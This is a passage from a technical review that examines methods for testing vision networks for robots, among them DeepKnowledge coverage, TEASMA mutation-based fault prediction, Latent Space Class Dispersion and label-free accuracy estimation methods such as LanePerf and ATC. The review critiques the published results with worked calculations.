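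DeepKnowledge concludes that the chosen neurons contribute significantly to generalisation. However, it measured accuracy on images from the same dataset as before, so the gains do not show that the network copes better with a shift. Switching the neurons off and measuring accuracy in a new domain would be a more direct test. Gerasimou and colleagues did at least check their own selection at the level of neurons. They altered the most relevant pixels in each image and found that, in one network that classifies digits, the important neurons' outputs changed by 4.79 on average, against 1.09 for random neurons. In a network that steers a car, the figures were 2.83 and 1.16. That check is partly circular, because the same relevance method picked both the pixels and the neurons.

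Coverage itself depended heavily on how many neurons the researchers included. The table gives the scores of two networks on their full test sets.

| Share of candidate neurons | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | LeNet1, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.69% (14 neurons) | 45.27% (17 neurons) |
| 20% | 38.76% | 1.64% |
| 30% | 25.57% | 0.35% |
| 40% | 13.12% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.62% (73 neurons) | 0.00% |

Some decline is expected because each additional neuron multiplies the number of combinations. The decline means that a tester can move the same test set's coverage from 83% to below 1% by changing one setting.

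### Too few combinations

The published formula cannot produce these figures. Fourteen neurons with at least two clusters each have at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. Each image covers exactly one combination, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could cover at most 61%, which is less than the reported 82.69%. The same calculation rules out the scores that Missaoui and colleagues report for the smallest neuron set in all six pairings of network and dataset. With 73 neurons there would be at least 9.4 × 10²¹ combinations, and any realistic test set would score practically zero.

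The researchers give the counts behind two of the scores. The test set reached 86 of 104 combinations for 14 neurons, and 11,994 of 1,934,664 for 73 neurons. These counts match the percentages, so the division is right and the difference must come from what the program counts as a combination.

One explanation is that the program counts combinations within each layer and adds up the totals. If the 14 neurons were split six, five and three across three layers, with two clusters per neuron, there would be 2⁶ + 2⁵ + 2³ = 64 + 32 + 8 = 104 combinations, exactly the reported number. This would also explain how 10,000 images could reach 11,994 combinations, because each image would reach one in every layer. It would also be consistent with the tool's origins in DeepImportance, which analyses one layer at a time.

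Another experiment supports the same conclusion. With LeNet1 and Fashion MNIST, coverage was 30.23% using 30% of the neurons and 38.32% using all of them. Adding neurons to a set can raise a score summed over layers, but it can't raise the score under the published formula, because an extra neuron with two clusters doubles the total number of combinations and at most doubles the number reached.

This layer-by-layer count remains a reconstruction. The public record of Missaoui and colleagues' preprint lists only the version of 25 March 2024 and no correction, and the formula in that version is the product over all neurons. A team that programmed the formula from the paper would get scores near zero where the original tool gives 40% or 80%. If the count does go layer by layer, the score also ignores combinations across layers and depends mostly on the layer with the most chosen neurons. In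 the reconstruction above, the group of six would supply 64 of the 104 combinations.

### Comparing datasets with no images in common

The Hellinger distance has a more basic problem. Its formula subtracts the j-th entry of one distribution from the j-th entry of the other, which makes sense only if both entries refer to the same thing. In DeepKnowledge, the entries are images, and a picture of a shirt in Fashion MNIST has no counterpart among the digits of MNIST.

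The idea came from work on language, where the problem doesn't arise. In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) trained a network with 1,500 neurons on Wikipedia text and then applied it to film reviews. They recorded which words each neuron responded to most strongly. Wikipedia and film reviews share much of their vocabulary, so the two distributions have entries in common. One neuron responded to "no" in both, so its distance was low, while another preferred different words in the reviews and its distance was high. Rethmeier and colleagues point out that in computer vision, simply combining the images that activate a neuron does not give interpretable results. They also caution against directly comparing the distances of neurons with different numbers of preferred inputs, whereas DeepKnowledge applies one band to all its neurons.

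The formula has two obvious readings for images, and neither works. If every image counts as a separate item, the two distributions never overlap, and every neuron that has preferred inputs in both datasets gets a distance of 1. The program evidently does something else, because Missaoui and colleagues report distances no higher than about 0.25. Pairing the images by their position in each dataset would make the distance depend on the order of the images, which is arbitrary. For example, if a neuron's distribution is (0.9, 0.1) in both datasets, the distance is 0, but swapping the two images in one dataset raises it to 0.63.

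The distance would be meaningful if the entries were properties that occur in both domains, such as "person partly hidden" or "strong backlight". But someone would have to label the images with these properties or derive the properties automatically, which would make the method less convenient. Rethmeier and colleagues also note that the distance is ill-defined when a neuron has no preferred inputs in one of the datasets. DeepKnowledge sets the distance to 0 in that case, which is also the value for a perfect match. The selection excludes such neurons only because it has a lower limit of 0.01 on the distance.

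The choice of the second dataset also has a large effect. When Missaoui and colleagues replaced Fashion MNIST with EMNIST for LeNet1 and kept the other settings the same, the number of transfer knowledge neurons fell from 29 to 12, and coverage with 30% of them rose from 30.23% to 71.43%. For LeNet5 on SVHN, switching from EMNIST to German traffic signs lowered coverage from 39.71% to 14.01%. Most of the selected neurons also changed. If some neurons were generally responsible for handling new domains, more of them should appear in both selections.

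Missaoui and colleagues recommend that both datasets come from the same broad category, so that they share important features. This is sensible, though their own pairing of digits with clothing hardly follows it. For a warehouse vehicle, the advice would require selecting neurons and computing a score separately for dim aisles, dusty aisles and a new camera.

### Adversarial images, natural shift and accuracy

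The main evidence that the score detects unusual data comes from adversarial images. Missaoui and colleagues enlarged each test set by 30% with images from one of four attack algorithms and measured how much coverage rose. They did not enlarge the test sets with ordinary images for comparison, but they also measured coverage on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of each clean test set. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, going from three quarters to the full test set adds 2,500 clean images, which is close to the 3,000 adversarial ones. The table compares the increase in coverage from these clean images with the increase from the adversarial images, in percentage points.

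| Network and data | Share of neurons | Last 2,500 clean images | 3,000 adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 20% | 2.1 | 12.3 to 13.7 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 30% | 1.0 | 6.8 to 7.3 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.0 | 8.1 to 8.4 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.0 | under 0.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.9 | 6.2 to 6.4 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.6 | under 0.1 |

For LeNet4, the adversarial images clearly add more coverage than ordinary ones would. The same is true for the two CIFAR-10 networks with 20% of the neurons, but with 30% the adversarial images add almost nothing, and much less than the clean images did. Because changing this one setting can reverse the result, the increase in coverage is not a dependable way to detect unusual data.

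The attacks also changed scores on the older criteria. Plain neuron coverage did not change on the two MNIST networks, so DeepKnowledge is more sensitive than plain neuron coverage there. But k-multisection coverage rose by more percentage points than DeepKnowledge's 20% version in all 20 pairings of network and attack. The two scores measure different things, so a larger rise doesn't prove that k-multisection coverage is better, but these results give little reason to prefer the newer measure.

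Even a consistent response to adversarial images would be weak evidence of how coverage responds to fog or a new warehouse, which alter images in other ways. A test relevant to robots would add images from a real second site, compare the rise in coverage with the rise from an equal number of images from the old site, and repeat this for several sites. Missaoui and colleagues used natural data from other domains to choose the neurons, but did not add such data to a test set and report the change in coverage.

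The DeepKnowledge paper also reports that its score correlates positively with earlier criteria, but a positive correlation is almost guaranteed because all of these scores tend to rise as a test set grows.

The DeepKnowledge experiments also did not test whether the score predicts accuracy in a new domain. Some of the dataset pairings make such a test impossible, because a digit classifier has no correct answer for a picture of a shirt. The formula also uses no labels, so if a person detector missed everyone in the dim aisles, the images from those aisles could still reach new combinations and raise its coverage. In a safety case, a high score could at most support a claim that the test images varied in ways the network responds to. Showing that the detector finds people in those aisles would need separate evidence, from labelled images or a validated estimate of accuracy.

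### Use on search-and-rescue drones

At least one research project, SESAME, has applied DeepKnowledge to robots. The European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, lists a quality assurance toolset for multi-robot systems, including tools for their learned components. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the project's researchers, describes three drones that search for people with tiny YOLOv4, a small object detector. Besides scoring tests, DeepKnowledge here analyses the neuron outputs that each image produces during flight and estimates how uncertain the detector's result is.

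DeepKnowledge works alongside SafeML, which compares recent camera images statistically with the training images, and SINADRA, which estimates the risk of having missed someone. In the trial that Nikolaou and colleagues report, the combined uncertainty exceeded a threshold of 90% at high altitude, so the drone descended. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and accuracy reached 99.8%.

The result shows that a monitor can trigger a useful manoeuvre, but it shows little about DeepKnowledge, because Nikolaou and colleagues give no separate figures for the three tools and no coverage score. They also don't state the accuracy at high altitude or the number of images behind the 99.8%. People look larger from lower down, so a drone that always descended might do equally well. The 75% uncertainty cannot be the probability that the detector is wrong, since the accuracy was 99.8%, so it is hard to justify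 a threshold of 90% or any other value.

The application also goes beyond the 2024 experiments, in which Missaoui and colleagues tested only classifiers and left object detectors such as YOLO for future work. Nikolaou and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the coverage score to a network that outputs many boxes per image. Missaoui and Gerasimou also co-wrote the drone study, and no independent team appears to have published a replication of either the coverage results or the neuron selection.

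## TEASMA, which turns a test-set score into a predicted fault detection rate

A coverage score of 70% has no practical meaning unless we know how it relates to the number of faults the test set would expose. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, found that this relationship varies greatly between networks. On one of their measures, a score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting 80% of the faults in one image classifier but only 20% in another. TEASMA therefore uses each network's own training data to calibrate the score and convert it into a predicted fault detection rate, the share of the network's known distinct faults that a test set exposes. The prediction doesn't require labels for the new test set, so a team can check whether the set is thorough enough before paying people to label it.

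TEASMA accepts any adequacy score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried it with the two kinds of surprise coverage, input distribution coverage, and the mutation score. The mutation score predicted the fault detection rate best.

### Mutation scores

Mutation testing comes from ordinary software testing. As *DeepMutation* (2018) describes it, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small artificial fault such as a changed plus sign. It then runs each mutant on the tests that the original program passed. A test that exposes the fault "kills" the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the test set kills.

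For a neural network, the tool can make the change after training, for example by adding noise to the weights, blocking a neuron's output or duplicating a layer. It can also make the change before training, for example by mislabelling some of the training images, but then it has to train every mutant from scratch. DeepCrime, which makes its changes before training, imitates faults that developers have made, but it is much slower. On one small digit classifier, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed over 123 hours with DeepCrime and under 49 minutes with changes made after training.

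Retraining also adds randomness. *D-Score* (2023) points out that retraining an unaltered network on the same data often changes some of its decisions, so a different output doesn't prove that the test detected the artificial fault. DeepCrime deals with this by training many copies of each version and comparing them statistically. TEASMA avoids the problem by changing networks only after training.

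There are several ways to calculate the score. Suppose a classifier has four classes (person, pallet, forklift and empty aisle) and gets all four of these test images right, while its three mutants do as follows:

| Image | Mutant A | Mutant B | Mutant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | wrong | wrong | right |
| Second person | right | wrong | right |
| Pallet | wrong | wrong | right |
| Forklift | right | wrong | right |

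The simplest score is the share of mutants that at least one image kills, which is 2/3, or 67%. The version in *DeepMutation* counts classes within each mutant. With three mutants and four classes, there are 12 combinations. Mutant A fails on two classes and mutant B on three, so the score is 5/12, or 42%. This score can't exceed 75% until the test set includes an empty aisle. A third version averages the share of mutants that each image kills, which gives 50%. TEASMA uses the class-based version because it tracked faults best. That version's definition counts only images that the original network classifies correctly, but those can't be identified in an unlabelled test set, so TEASMA compares each mutant's answer with the original's.

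### Counting faults by clustering

A network has no faulty line of code to point to, and a hundred misclassified images may share one cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) therefore groups the errors and counts each group as one fault. It uses VGG16, a standard image network, to turn each misclassified image into 512 numbers, then adds the true class and the class that the tested network chose. The UMAP algorithm compresses these lists while keeping similar images close together, and the HDBSCAN algorithm finds the dense groups. If a network has five faults, a test set with 40 errors from one group detects 20% of the faults, while a test set with three errors from three groups detects 60%.

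Aghababaeyan and colleagues call this an approximation. To check it, they added 85% of a group's images to the training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the other 15%, but they did this only for the ten largest groups in each of two networks. They also discarded the errors that fit no group, which made up 3% to 9% of the test errors, depending on the network. For a robot, these isolated errors could include a rare and dangerous failure, such as missing a person crouching behind a pallet.

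The number of faults seems to depend heavily on the clustering settings. In the 2021 experiments, a LeNet-5 network misclassified 8,055 of 60,000 training digits, and clustering its training and test errors produced 85 groups. For TEASMA, a better-trained LeNet-5 misclassified only about 2,400 of the same digits, but clustering produced 307 groups. The more accurate network is unlikely to have had over three times as many faults.

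### Fitting the curve

TEASMA works as follows.

1. Find the network's errors on its training data and cluster them into faults.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, 300 of each size. Vary the size until the smallest subsets detect almost none of the faults and the largest detect almost all.
3. Calculate each subset's adequacy score and fault detection rate.
4. Fit a straight line, a quadratic curve, an exponential curve and a regression tree, which splits the scores into ranges and predicts the average rate in each.
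5. Test each fit on subsets that played no part in it, and keep the one with the highest R², the share of the variation in the rate that the fit explains. If even the best fit predicts poorly, the score is no use for this network.
6. Calculate the new test set's score with the same mutants and settings, and read off the predicted rate with a 95% prediction interval.

Suppose a team wants to detect at least 80% of the faults, and TEASMA predicts 84% for its new test set, with an interval from 77% to 91%. Because the lower end is below 80%, a cautious team would collect more images before labelling any. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues let the team choose the threshold and how cautious to be.

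### Results on eight networks

On training data, the fits had an R² of at least 0.98 for all four scores on all eight networks. The harder test was to predict the fault detection rate for subsets of each dataset's standard test images. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of those predictions in percentage points.

| Network and data | Faults | Mutation score | Distance-based surprise coverage | Input distribution coverage |
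|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 307 | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 354 | 11 | 24 | 23 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 191 | 12 | 26 | 25 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 512 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 607 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| VGG16, house numbers | 590 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-100 | 718 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 3,118 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

The mutation score had the smallest error on six of the eight networks, and its error averaged 9 points. The table omits likelihood-based surprise coverage because its predictions were inaccurate. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on test images from the same dataset, the actual fault detection rates were roughly 1.5 to 8 times the predicted ones.

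The prediction intervals are probably too narrow for the same reason. For LeNet-5 on digits, predictions from the mutation score were typically off by 3 points on held-out training subsets, which would suggest a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. On test images, they were typically off by 12 points. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do not report how often the actual rate fell inside the interval.

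More seriously, the scores may contribute little beyond the size of the test set. A larger random subset kills more mutants and also contains more faults. If a fault accounts for 20 of 50,000 training images, a random subset of 1,000 images has a 33% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 20/50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰), and a subset of 5,000 has an 86% chance. One could therefore predict a random subset's fault detection rate quite well from its size alone.

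The averaged mutation score, which doesn't grow with the test set, supports this suspicion. Its correlation with the fault detection rate was below 0.1 on every network, while that of the class-based version reached at least 0.98. A regression on size alone and correlations among subsets of equal size would help to settle the matter, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report neither. A team choosing between two sets of 2,000 images would need the equal-size correlations.

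TEASMA also requires a lot of computation. It took about five times as long with the mutation score as with distance-based surprise coverage, and eight times as long as with input distribution coverage. All the experiments together would have taken about five months on one graphics processor. A team has to fit the curve only once per network, but must do so again whenever it retrains. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues still recommend the mutation score for critical uses such as autonomous driving. However, three of them left mutation-based methods out of the comparison in *CAFD*, a later paper about choosing images to label, because they considered those methods too computationally demanding and often impractical (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026).

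### Test sets from another domain

TEASMA assumes that the test set and the training data have similar distributions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that this is a minor limitation, because if a shift makes accuracy poor, the network needs retraining and the quality of the test set no longer matters. But a team has to label images to find out that accuracy is poor, and TEASMA is meant to be used before labelling. A shift can also leave overall accuracy high while the network fails in one condition, such as the dim aisles of a warehouse.

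The relation between score and faults may change in a new domain. For example, fog could make a network's decisions less stable, so foggy images would kill more mutants and raise the score. The old curve would then predict a higher fault detection rate even if the images exposed no more faults.

The faults may change too, and the published evaluation could not have detected this. It assigns every misclassified test image to the nearest group of training errors, so it never counts a new kind of fault. It also leaves out groups that contain no test images. If a network has 300 groups and the available test images fall into only 200 of them, a subset that covers those 200 scores 100%, although it exposes none of the other 100 known faults.

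Even without a shift in conditions, a network's training errors can be a poor guide to its later errors. One of the networks that Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained misclassified 151 of 73,257 training images of house numbers, but 3,009 of 26,032 test images. Applying TEASMA to that network would mean inferring its faults from the 151 training errors.

A team could refit the curve on labelled images from the new site, but that would need many of the labels the method was meant to postpone. Researchers could test the method on a second site that already has labels, by predicting the rate with the old curve and checking it against a fresh clustering of that site's errors. Without such a test, a predicted rate of 90% in a safety case supports only the claim that the test set probably exposes most of the kinds of error the network makes on data like its training data. The rate does not measure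 how often the robot will encounter those errors.

### Latent Space Class Dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, proposed a much cheaper signal that needs no mutants. They take the outputs of the network's last layer, before it converts them to probabilities, and find the average position of each class in the training data. The score for class i is the mean distance of its test images from that centre cᵢ, and the overall score is the mean over all N classes:

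LSCDᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σ distance(cᵢ, sᵢⱼ), and LSCD = (1/N) × Σ LSCDᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of test images in class i, and sᵢⱼ is the network's output for the j-th of them. If two images of people lie at distances 2 and 4 from the "person" centre and two images of pallets both lie at distance 1 from theirs, the class scores are 3 and 1 and the overall score is 2. Vekariya and colleagues consider a test set better when its score is higher, because such a set includes images unlike those the network has learned to handle.

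The tests used handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. A search applied fog, rain, blur and other changes to images and kept those the network misclassified. On traffic signs, the score was 55.7 for the original test set and between 187 and 189 for the altered images. On house numbers, it rose from 6.1 to 10.7, while distance-based surprise coverage fell. These shifts are simulated, and because the search kept only misclassified images, a large distance from the correct class is unsurprising.

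Vekariya and colleagues also trained 129 mutants with 15 kinds of realistic fault. They defined the mutation score as the share of test images on which a mutant and the original network disagree. Across the mutants, this score had an average correlation of 0.874 with their measure and 0.251 with distance-based surprise coverage. Calculating their measure for all 129 mutants took under three minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for a fast version of surprise coverage.

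However, the method needs the true class of every test image, and anyone who has those labels can calculate accuracy. In the same experiments, accuracy had a correlation of −0.954 with the mutation score, which is stronger than 0.874. This partly follows from the definition, because the original network classified 99.71% of the traffic signs correctly, so a mutant that disagreed with it on those images was nearly always wrong. The correlations also compare mutants, and a badly damaged network will have a high dispersion on any test set, so they are weak evidence that the measure can tell a good test set from a poor one. Labelling mistakes would also raise the dispersion, because a pallet labelled "person" lies far from the "person" centre.

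Vekariya and colleagues did not connect their measure to a fault detection rate. It might not work in TEASMA because it is an average over images and does not necessarily increase as the test set grows, much like the version of the mutation score that failed in TEASMA.

### Requirements for object detectors

All these experiments used image classifiers, which don't draw boxes. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted mutation scores to detectors on three robots. Its mutants are made by randomly switching off neurons while the network runs. A mutant's box matches one of the original detector's boxes if the class is the same and the IoU is above 0.5. An original box without a match is a "miss", and a mutant's box without a match is a "ghost". If the original finds ten objects and a mutant matches eight and adds one, there are two misses and one ghost, so the combined score is 3/11, or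 27%.

For a face detector on a mobile robot, the score that counted whole images was 100% for all three test sets, while the combined object score was 66% for images with one to three faces, 50% for those with four to nine, and 33% for those with ten or more. But a miss here means a difference from the original detector's output, so the score doesn't change if both versions overlook the same person. Lu and colleagues also do not connect the score to a fault detection rate.

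To be useful for detectors, TEASMA would first need a way to cluster missed objects, for which the network outputs no class. It could cluster them by the labelled part of the image, the object's size and how much of the object is hidden. Missed people would need their own curve, because a single rate gives a group of missed people the same weight as a group of misplaced pallet boxes. The predictions would then have to match labelled errors at a second site more closely than predictions based on the number of objects in the test set.

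Latent Space Class Dispersion would need a way to score a person the detector missed, perhaps from the network's internal values at the hand-drawn box. It would also need a separate term for position, since a box can have the right class and still be off by half its width. Because it requires labels, it would have to predict failures better than recall and IoU calculated from those same labels.

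## Estimating accuracy in a new domain with few labels or none

A test adequacy signal grades a test set, but a team that moves a robot to a new site also needs to know how often the network is right there. The simplest way to find out is to label a random sample of images from the new site. If the true accuracy is p and the team labels n independent images, the estimate will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

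of the truth about 95% of the time. For a true accuracy of 90%, that margin is 8.3 percentage points with 50 labels, 5.9 with 100 and 4.2 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The size of the recording hardly matters, so 200 labels are about as informative for a million images as for ten thousand.

This baseline is hard to beat. It needs only a random sample and correct labels, with no assumption about how the new site differs from the old one. It is also fairly quick, since labelling 200 images at half a minute each takes 100 minutes. Recall takes longer to estimate, because only images that contain people count towards it. If one image in ten contains a person, 200 images contain about 20 people, and the margin of error on a recall of 90% is 13 points. A sample of 200 people would require about 2,000 images, or 17 hours of labelling. The team can't save time by labelling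 only the images in which the detector found someone, because that would leave out those in which it missed everyone.

### Choosing which images to label

Researchers have proposed many ways to choose images that should be more informative than a random sample. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, in 30 settings, each pairing a network with a test set. Thirteen settings use the original test sets, and the other 17 use test sets with one of five kinds of shift: corruptions such as blur, adversarial changes, a switch to another dataset, a new mix of labels, or (for Android apps) data from later years. The shifted sets contain equal parts of old and new data.

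Each method selected samples of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Zhang and colleagues then compared the network's accuracy on the selected inputs with its accuracy on the whole set. For networks that output a steering angle, they measured accuracy as one minus the root mean square error. The table gives the average error for ten of the methods.

| Method | What it selects | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
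| Random | Any input, with equal probability | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation | A set whose features vary widely | 2.2 |
| Geometric diversity | A set whose features span a large volume | 2.2 |
| PACE | Representatives of each cluster | 3.3 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | A set distributed like the whole test set | 5.1 |
| k-multisection coverage | Inputs that reach new sections | 8.5 |
| Neuron coverage | Inputs that activate new neurons | 15.5 |
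| DeepEST | Inputs likely to reveal errors, by adaptive sampling | 17.2 |
| DeepGini | Inputs on which the network is least certain | 35.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | The most surprising inputs | 73.1 |

(The last two work only on classifiers, so their averages cover 22 settings.)

Random selection had the lowest average error. On the 22 classifier settings its error was 1.97 points, close to the 2.2 or so that the sampling formula predicts for those accuracies and budgets, so the result wasn't due to chance. The best diversity methods were standard deviation and geometric diversity, with errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points on the classifiers. Both measure variety with features from a separate pretrained network. Neuron coverage, which Zhang and colleagues also class as a diversity metric, performed worse. On the steering networks it had the highest error of any method, at 20 points.

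A cautious reading of Zhang and colleagues' results is that no method beat random selection on average, though some did in particular settings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that encourage diversity estimate accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it, but they count random selection among the methods that encourage diversity. On classifiers with a new mix of labels, cross-entropy sampling had an average error of 1.06 points, against 1.59 for random selection, but that average covers only three settings. Geometric diversity did better than random selection with 500 to 1,000 labels (0.44 points against 1.29), but Zhang and colleagues tested budgets that large on only one network, which classifies film reviews.

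Surprise did so badly because it tends to select inputs that the network misclassifies. On a test set in which half the digits were adversarial, the true accuracy was 50%. The network misclassified every image that distance-based surprise selected, so the estimated accuracy was zero. Those images are useful for debugging, but a team can't use them to calculate accuracy in the ordinary way.

Weights can correct for uneven selection. Suppose a method flags 100 of 1,000 images as suspicious, and the team labels a random 50 of those and a random 50 of the other 900. It finds 25 errors in the first group and one in the second. The plain accuracy on the 100 labeled images is 74%. Weighting each group by its size gives an error rate of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%, so the estimated accuracy is 93.2%. Zhang and colleagues define the estimate as plain accuracy on the selected inputs, which puts any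 method that looks for errors at a disadvantage. DeepEST's error on classifiers was 22.68 points, and weights might have reduced it considerably.

The networks in the comparison were also small, with between 7,206 and 19 million parameters. They classified digits, film reviews and Android apps or predicted steering angles, and none was an object detector. The ranking of the other 14 methods may not hold for detectors, but the result for random selection should, because the sampling formula doesn't depend on the network.

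### Predicting the quality of lane detection

Labelling random samples becomes impractical when data arrive continuously from many places. A fleet of cars records new roads and weather every day, and people would have to label a new sample for each combination. Label-free estimation instead predicts a model's score from the unlabelled data. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) applies it to lane detectors, which find lane markings in camera images so that a car can steer between them.

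They measure a lane detector by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an image contains ten lane markings and the detector reports eight, six of which match real ones, then precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67.

LanePerf estimates this score from two inputs. One is a list of features from CLIP, a general image network that Wu and colleagues leave unchanged. These features reflect the lighting, weather and kind of road. The other input is the lane detector's internal features for each lane it reports. The number of lanes varies, so a small network processes each lane separately and the program averages the results. A second small network combines this average with the CLIP features and outputs an estimated F1 between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues train both small networks on labelled validation data from the detector's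 home domain, then apply them in other domains without labels.

When a detector reports no lanes in an image, it may have missed them or there may be none. For these images, LanePerf uses a placeholder learned in training in place of the missing lanes, and otherwise relies on the CLIP features. In one recording of a car making a turn, neither the detector's output nor the labels contained any lanes. LanePerf's estimate was closer to the actual score than that of a simpler method, which defaulted to zero. The same problem arises when a person detector is used in an empty aisle.

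That simpler method, average confidence, uses the mean confidence of the reported lanes as the estimate. It was one of five baselines that Wu and colleagues adapted from image classification. Another, average thresholded confidence (ATC), depends less on the exact confidence values. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of its validation images right. ATC finds the confidence that 90% of those images exceed, which might be 0.62. If only 78% of the images from a new site exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. For lanes, Wu and colleagues chose the threshold so that the share of reported lanes above it matched the F1 score on the validation data. Of the other three baselines, one adds a fixed correction to the average confidence, one measures the distance between old and new lane features, and one converts the detector's raw outputs into an "energy" score.

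The data came from OpenLane, a driving dataset with labels for scene, weather and time of day. Wu and colleagues trained three lane detectors of the same kind, one each on residential, clear-weather and daytime driving, and tested the estimates in ten other conditions. Each estimate covers a clip of about 200 consecutive frames. The table shows the average difference between estimated and actual F1 for three methods in six of the ten conditions.

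| New condition | Detector's actual F1 | LanePerf error | Average confidence error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.145 |
| Urban | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0.155 |
| Parking lot | 0.37 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| Rain | 0.47 | 0.117 | 0.135 | 0.241 |
| Fog | 0.63 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Night | 0.61 | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.143 |
| All ten conditions | | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.183 |

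LanePerf had the lowest error in eight of the ten conditions, but its lead over average confidence was small. The other three baselines had average errors between 0.168 and 0.213. LanePerf also ranked clips better, with a rank correlation of 0.727 between estimated and actual scores, compared with 0.669 for average confidence.

An error of 0.117 is large for this task. The detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.63 in their home conditions, and moving to a new condition changed the score by only 0.083 on average. The error and the change aren't strictly comparable, because the error is for single clips and the change is for whole conditions. Still, the comparison is reason to check how well one would do by predicting the home score for every clip, a baseline Wu and colleagues don't report. In parking lots, where the detector did worst and a warning would be most useful, the typical error was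 half the actual score.

The estimates are more useful for ranking clips. A constant prediction can't rank anything, so a correlation of 0.727 means the estimates contain information about which clips went badly. A team could use them to decide which clips to label and inspect first, as long as it doesn't treat those clips as a random sample.

Wu and colleagues also removed each input in turn. The CLIP features alone gave the worst results, worse than average confidence, so a description of the scene can't replace information from the detector. For changes in the time of day, the lane features alone did about as well as both inputs together.

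### Outside models, unseen networks and radar

ATC and average confidence rely entirely on the outputs of the network under test, which can be wrong with high confidence. Detectors pose a further problem because a missed object produces no box and usually no confidence score. Misses therefore affect the estimate only if they happen to coincide with lower confidence in the objects the detector reports.

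One remedy is to compare a classifier's outputs with those of a general model such as CLIP, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. The general model's probabilities start out almost equal for all classes, so the method first rescales them to resemble the classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the average.

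Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "person" and 0.1 for "pallet", while CLIP gives 0.3 and 0.7 after rescaling. The weights are 0.9/1.6 and 0.7/1.6, so the averaged probabilities are about 0.64 and 0.36. The agreement score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.61. If CLIP had also given 0.9 and 0.1, the score would have been 0.82. The method sets a threshold for this score on validation data, as ATC does for confidence, and counts the images below it as errors.

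Over 18 image datasets, the new method's estimates with CLIP were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 8.45 for ATC and 12.30 for average confidence. The new method was best on six of the datasets, but on digits its error was 12.42 points, compared with 1.97 for average confidence. ATC's error ranged from 2.45 points on one dataset to 19.48 on another. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, their method's average error rose only to 8.10 points. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that CLIP's knowledge accounts for less than two points of the method's accuracy.

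All these estimators must be recalibrated for each network. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of that work in *Learning to Evaluate* with MetaEvaluator, a small network trained on many other networks whose accuracy on many datasets is already known. Its inputs are three measures of how far a network's internal outputs on the new data differ from those on its training data, and a short list of numbers that represents that network. For a network outside its training set, MetaEvaluator adjusts only this list, using labelled datasets, and then estimates accuracy on the unlabelled target data.

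On five image classifiers that were not in the training pool, MetaEvaluator's average error was 3.76 points, against 17.49 for ATC. Evaluating a new network took one or two minutes, after a one-time preparation of about three hours. The method also requires labelled datasets. To build them, Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million images by using an image generator to alter the lighting, background or weather in real photographs. A robotics team would need similar datasets for its own task, and edited photographs may not reproduce the differences between two real warehouses.

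ATC's average error was 8.45 points in Li and colleagues' tests and 17.49 points in Pham and colleagues', which used different networks and datasets. An average error from a published benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the error at a new site. This includes the newer methods' averages of 3.76 and 6.53 points.

A radar detector has to decide whether each echo contains a target or only clutter, such as reflections from waves. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why average confidence tends to overestimate the accuracy of such a network, and proposes comparing the network's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. With two classes, the method assigns every output to a class so that the classes occur in those proportions and the average probability the network gave to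 the assigned classes is as high as possible. The estimated error rate is one minus that average.

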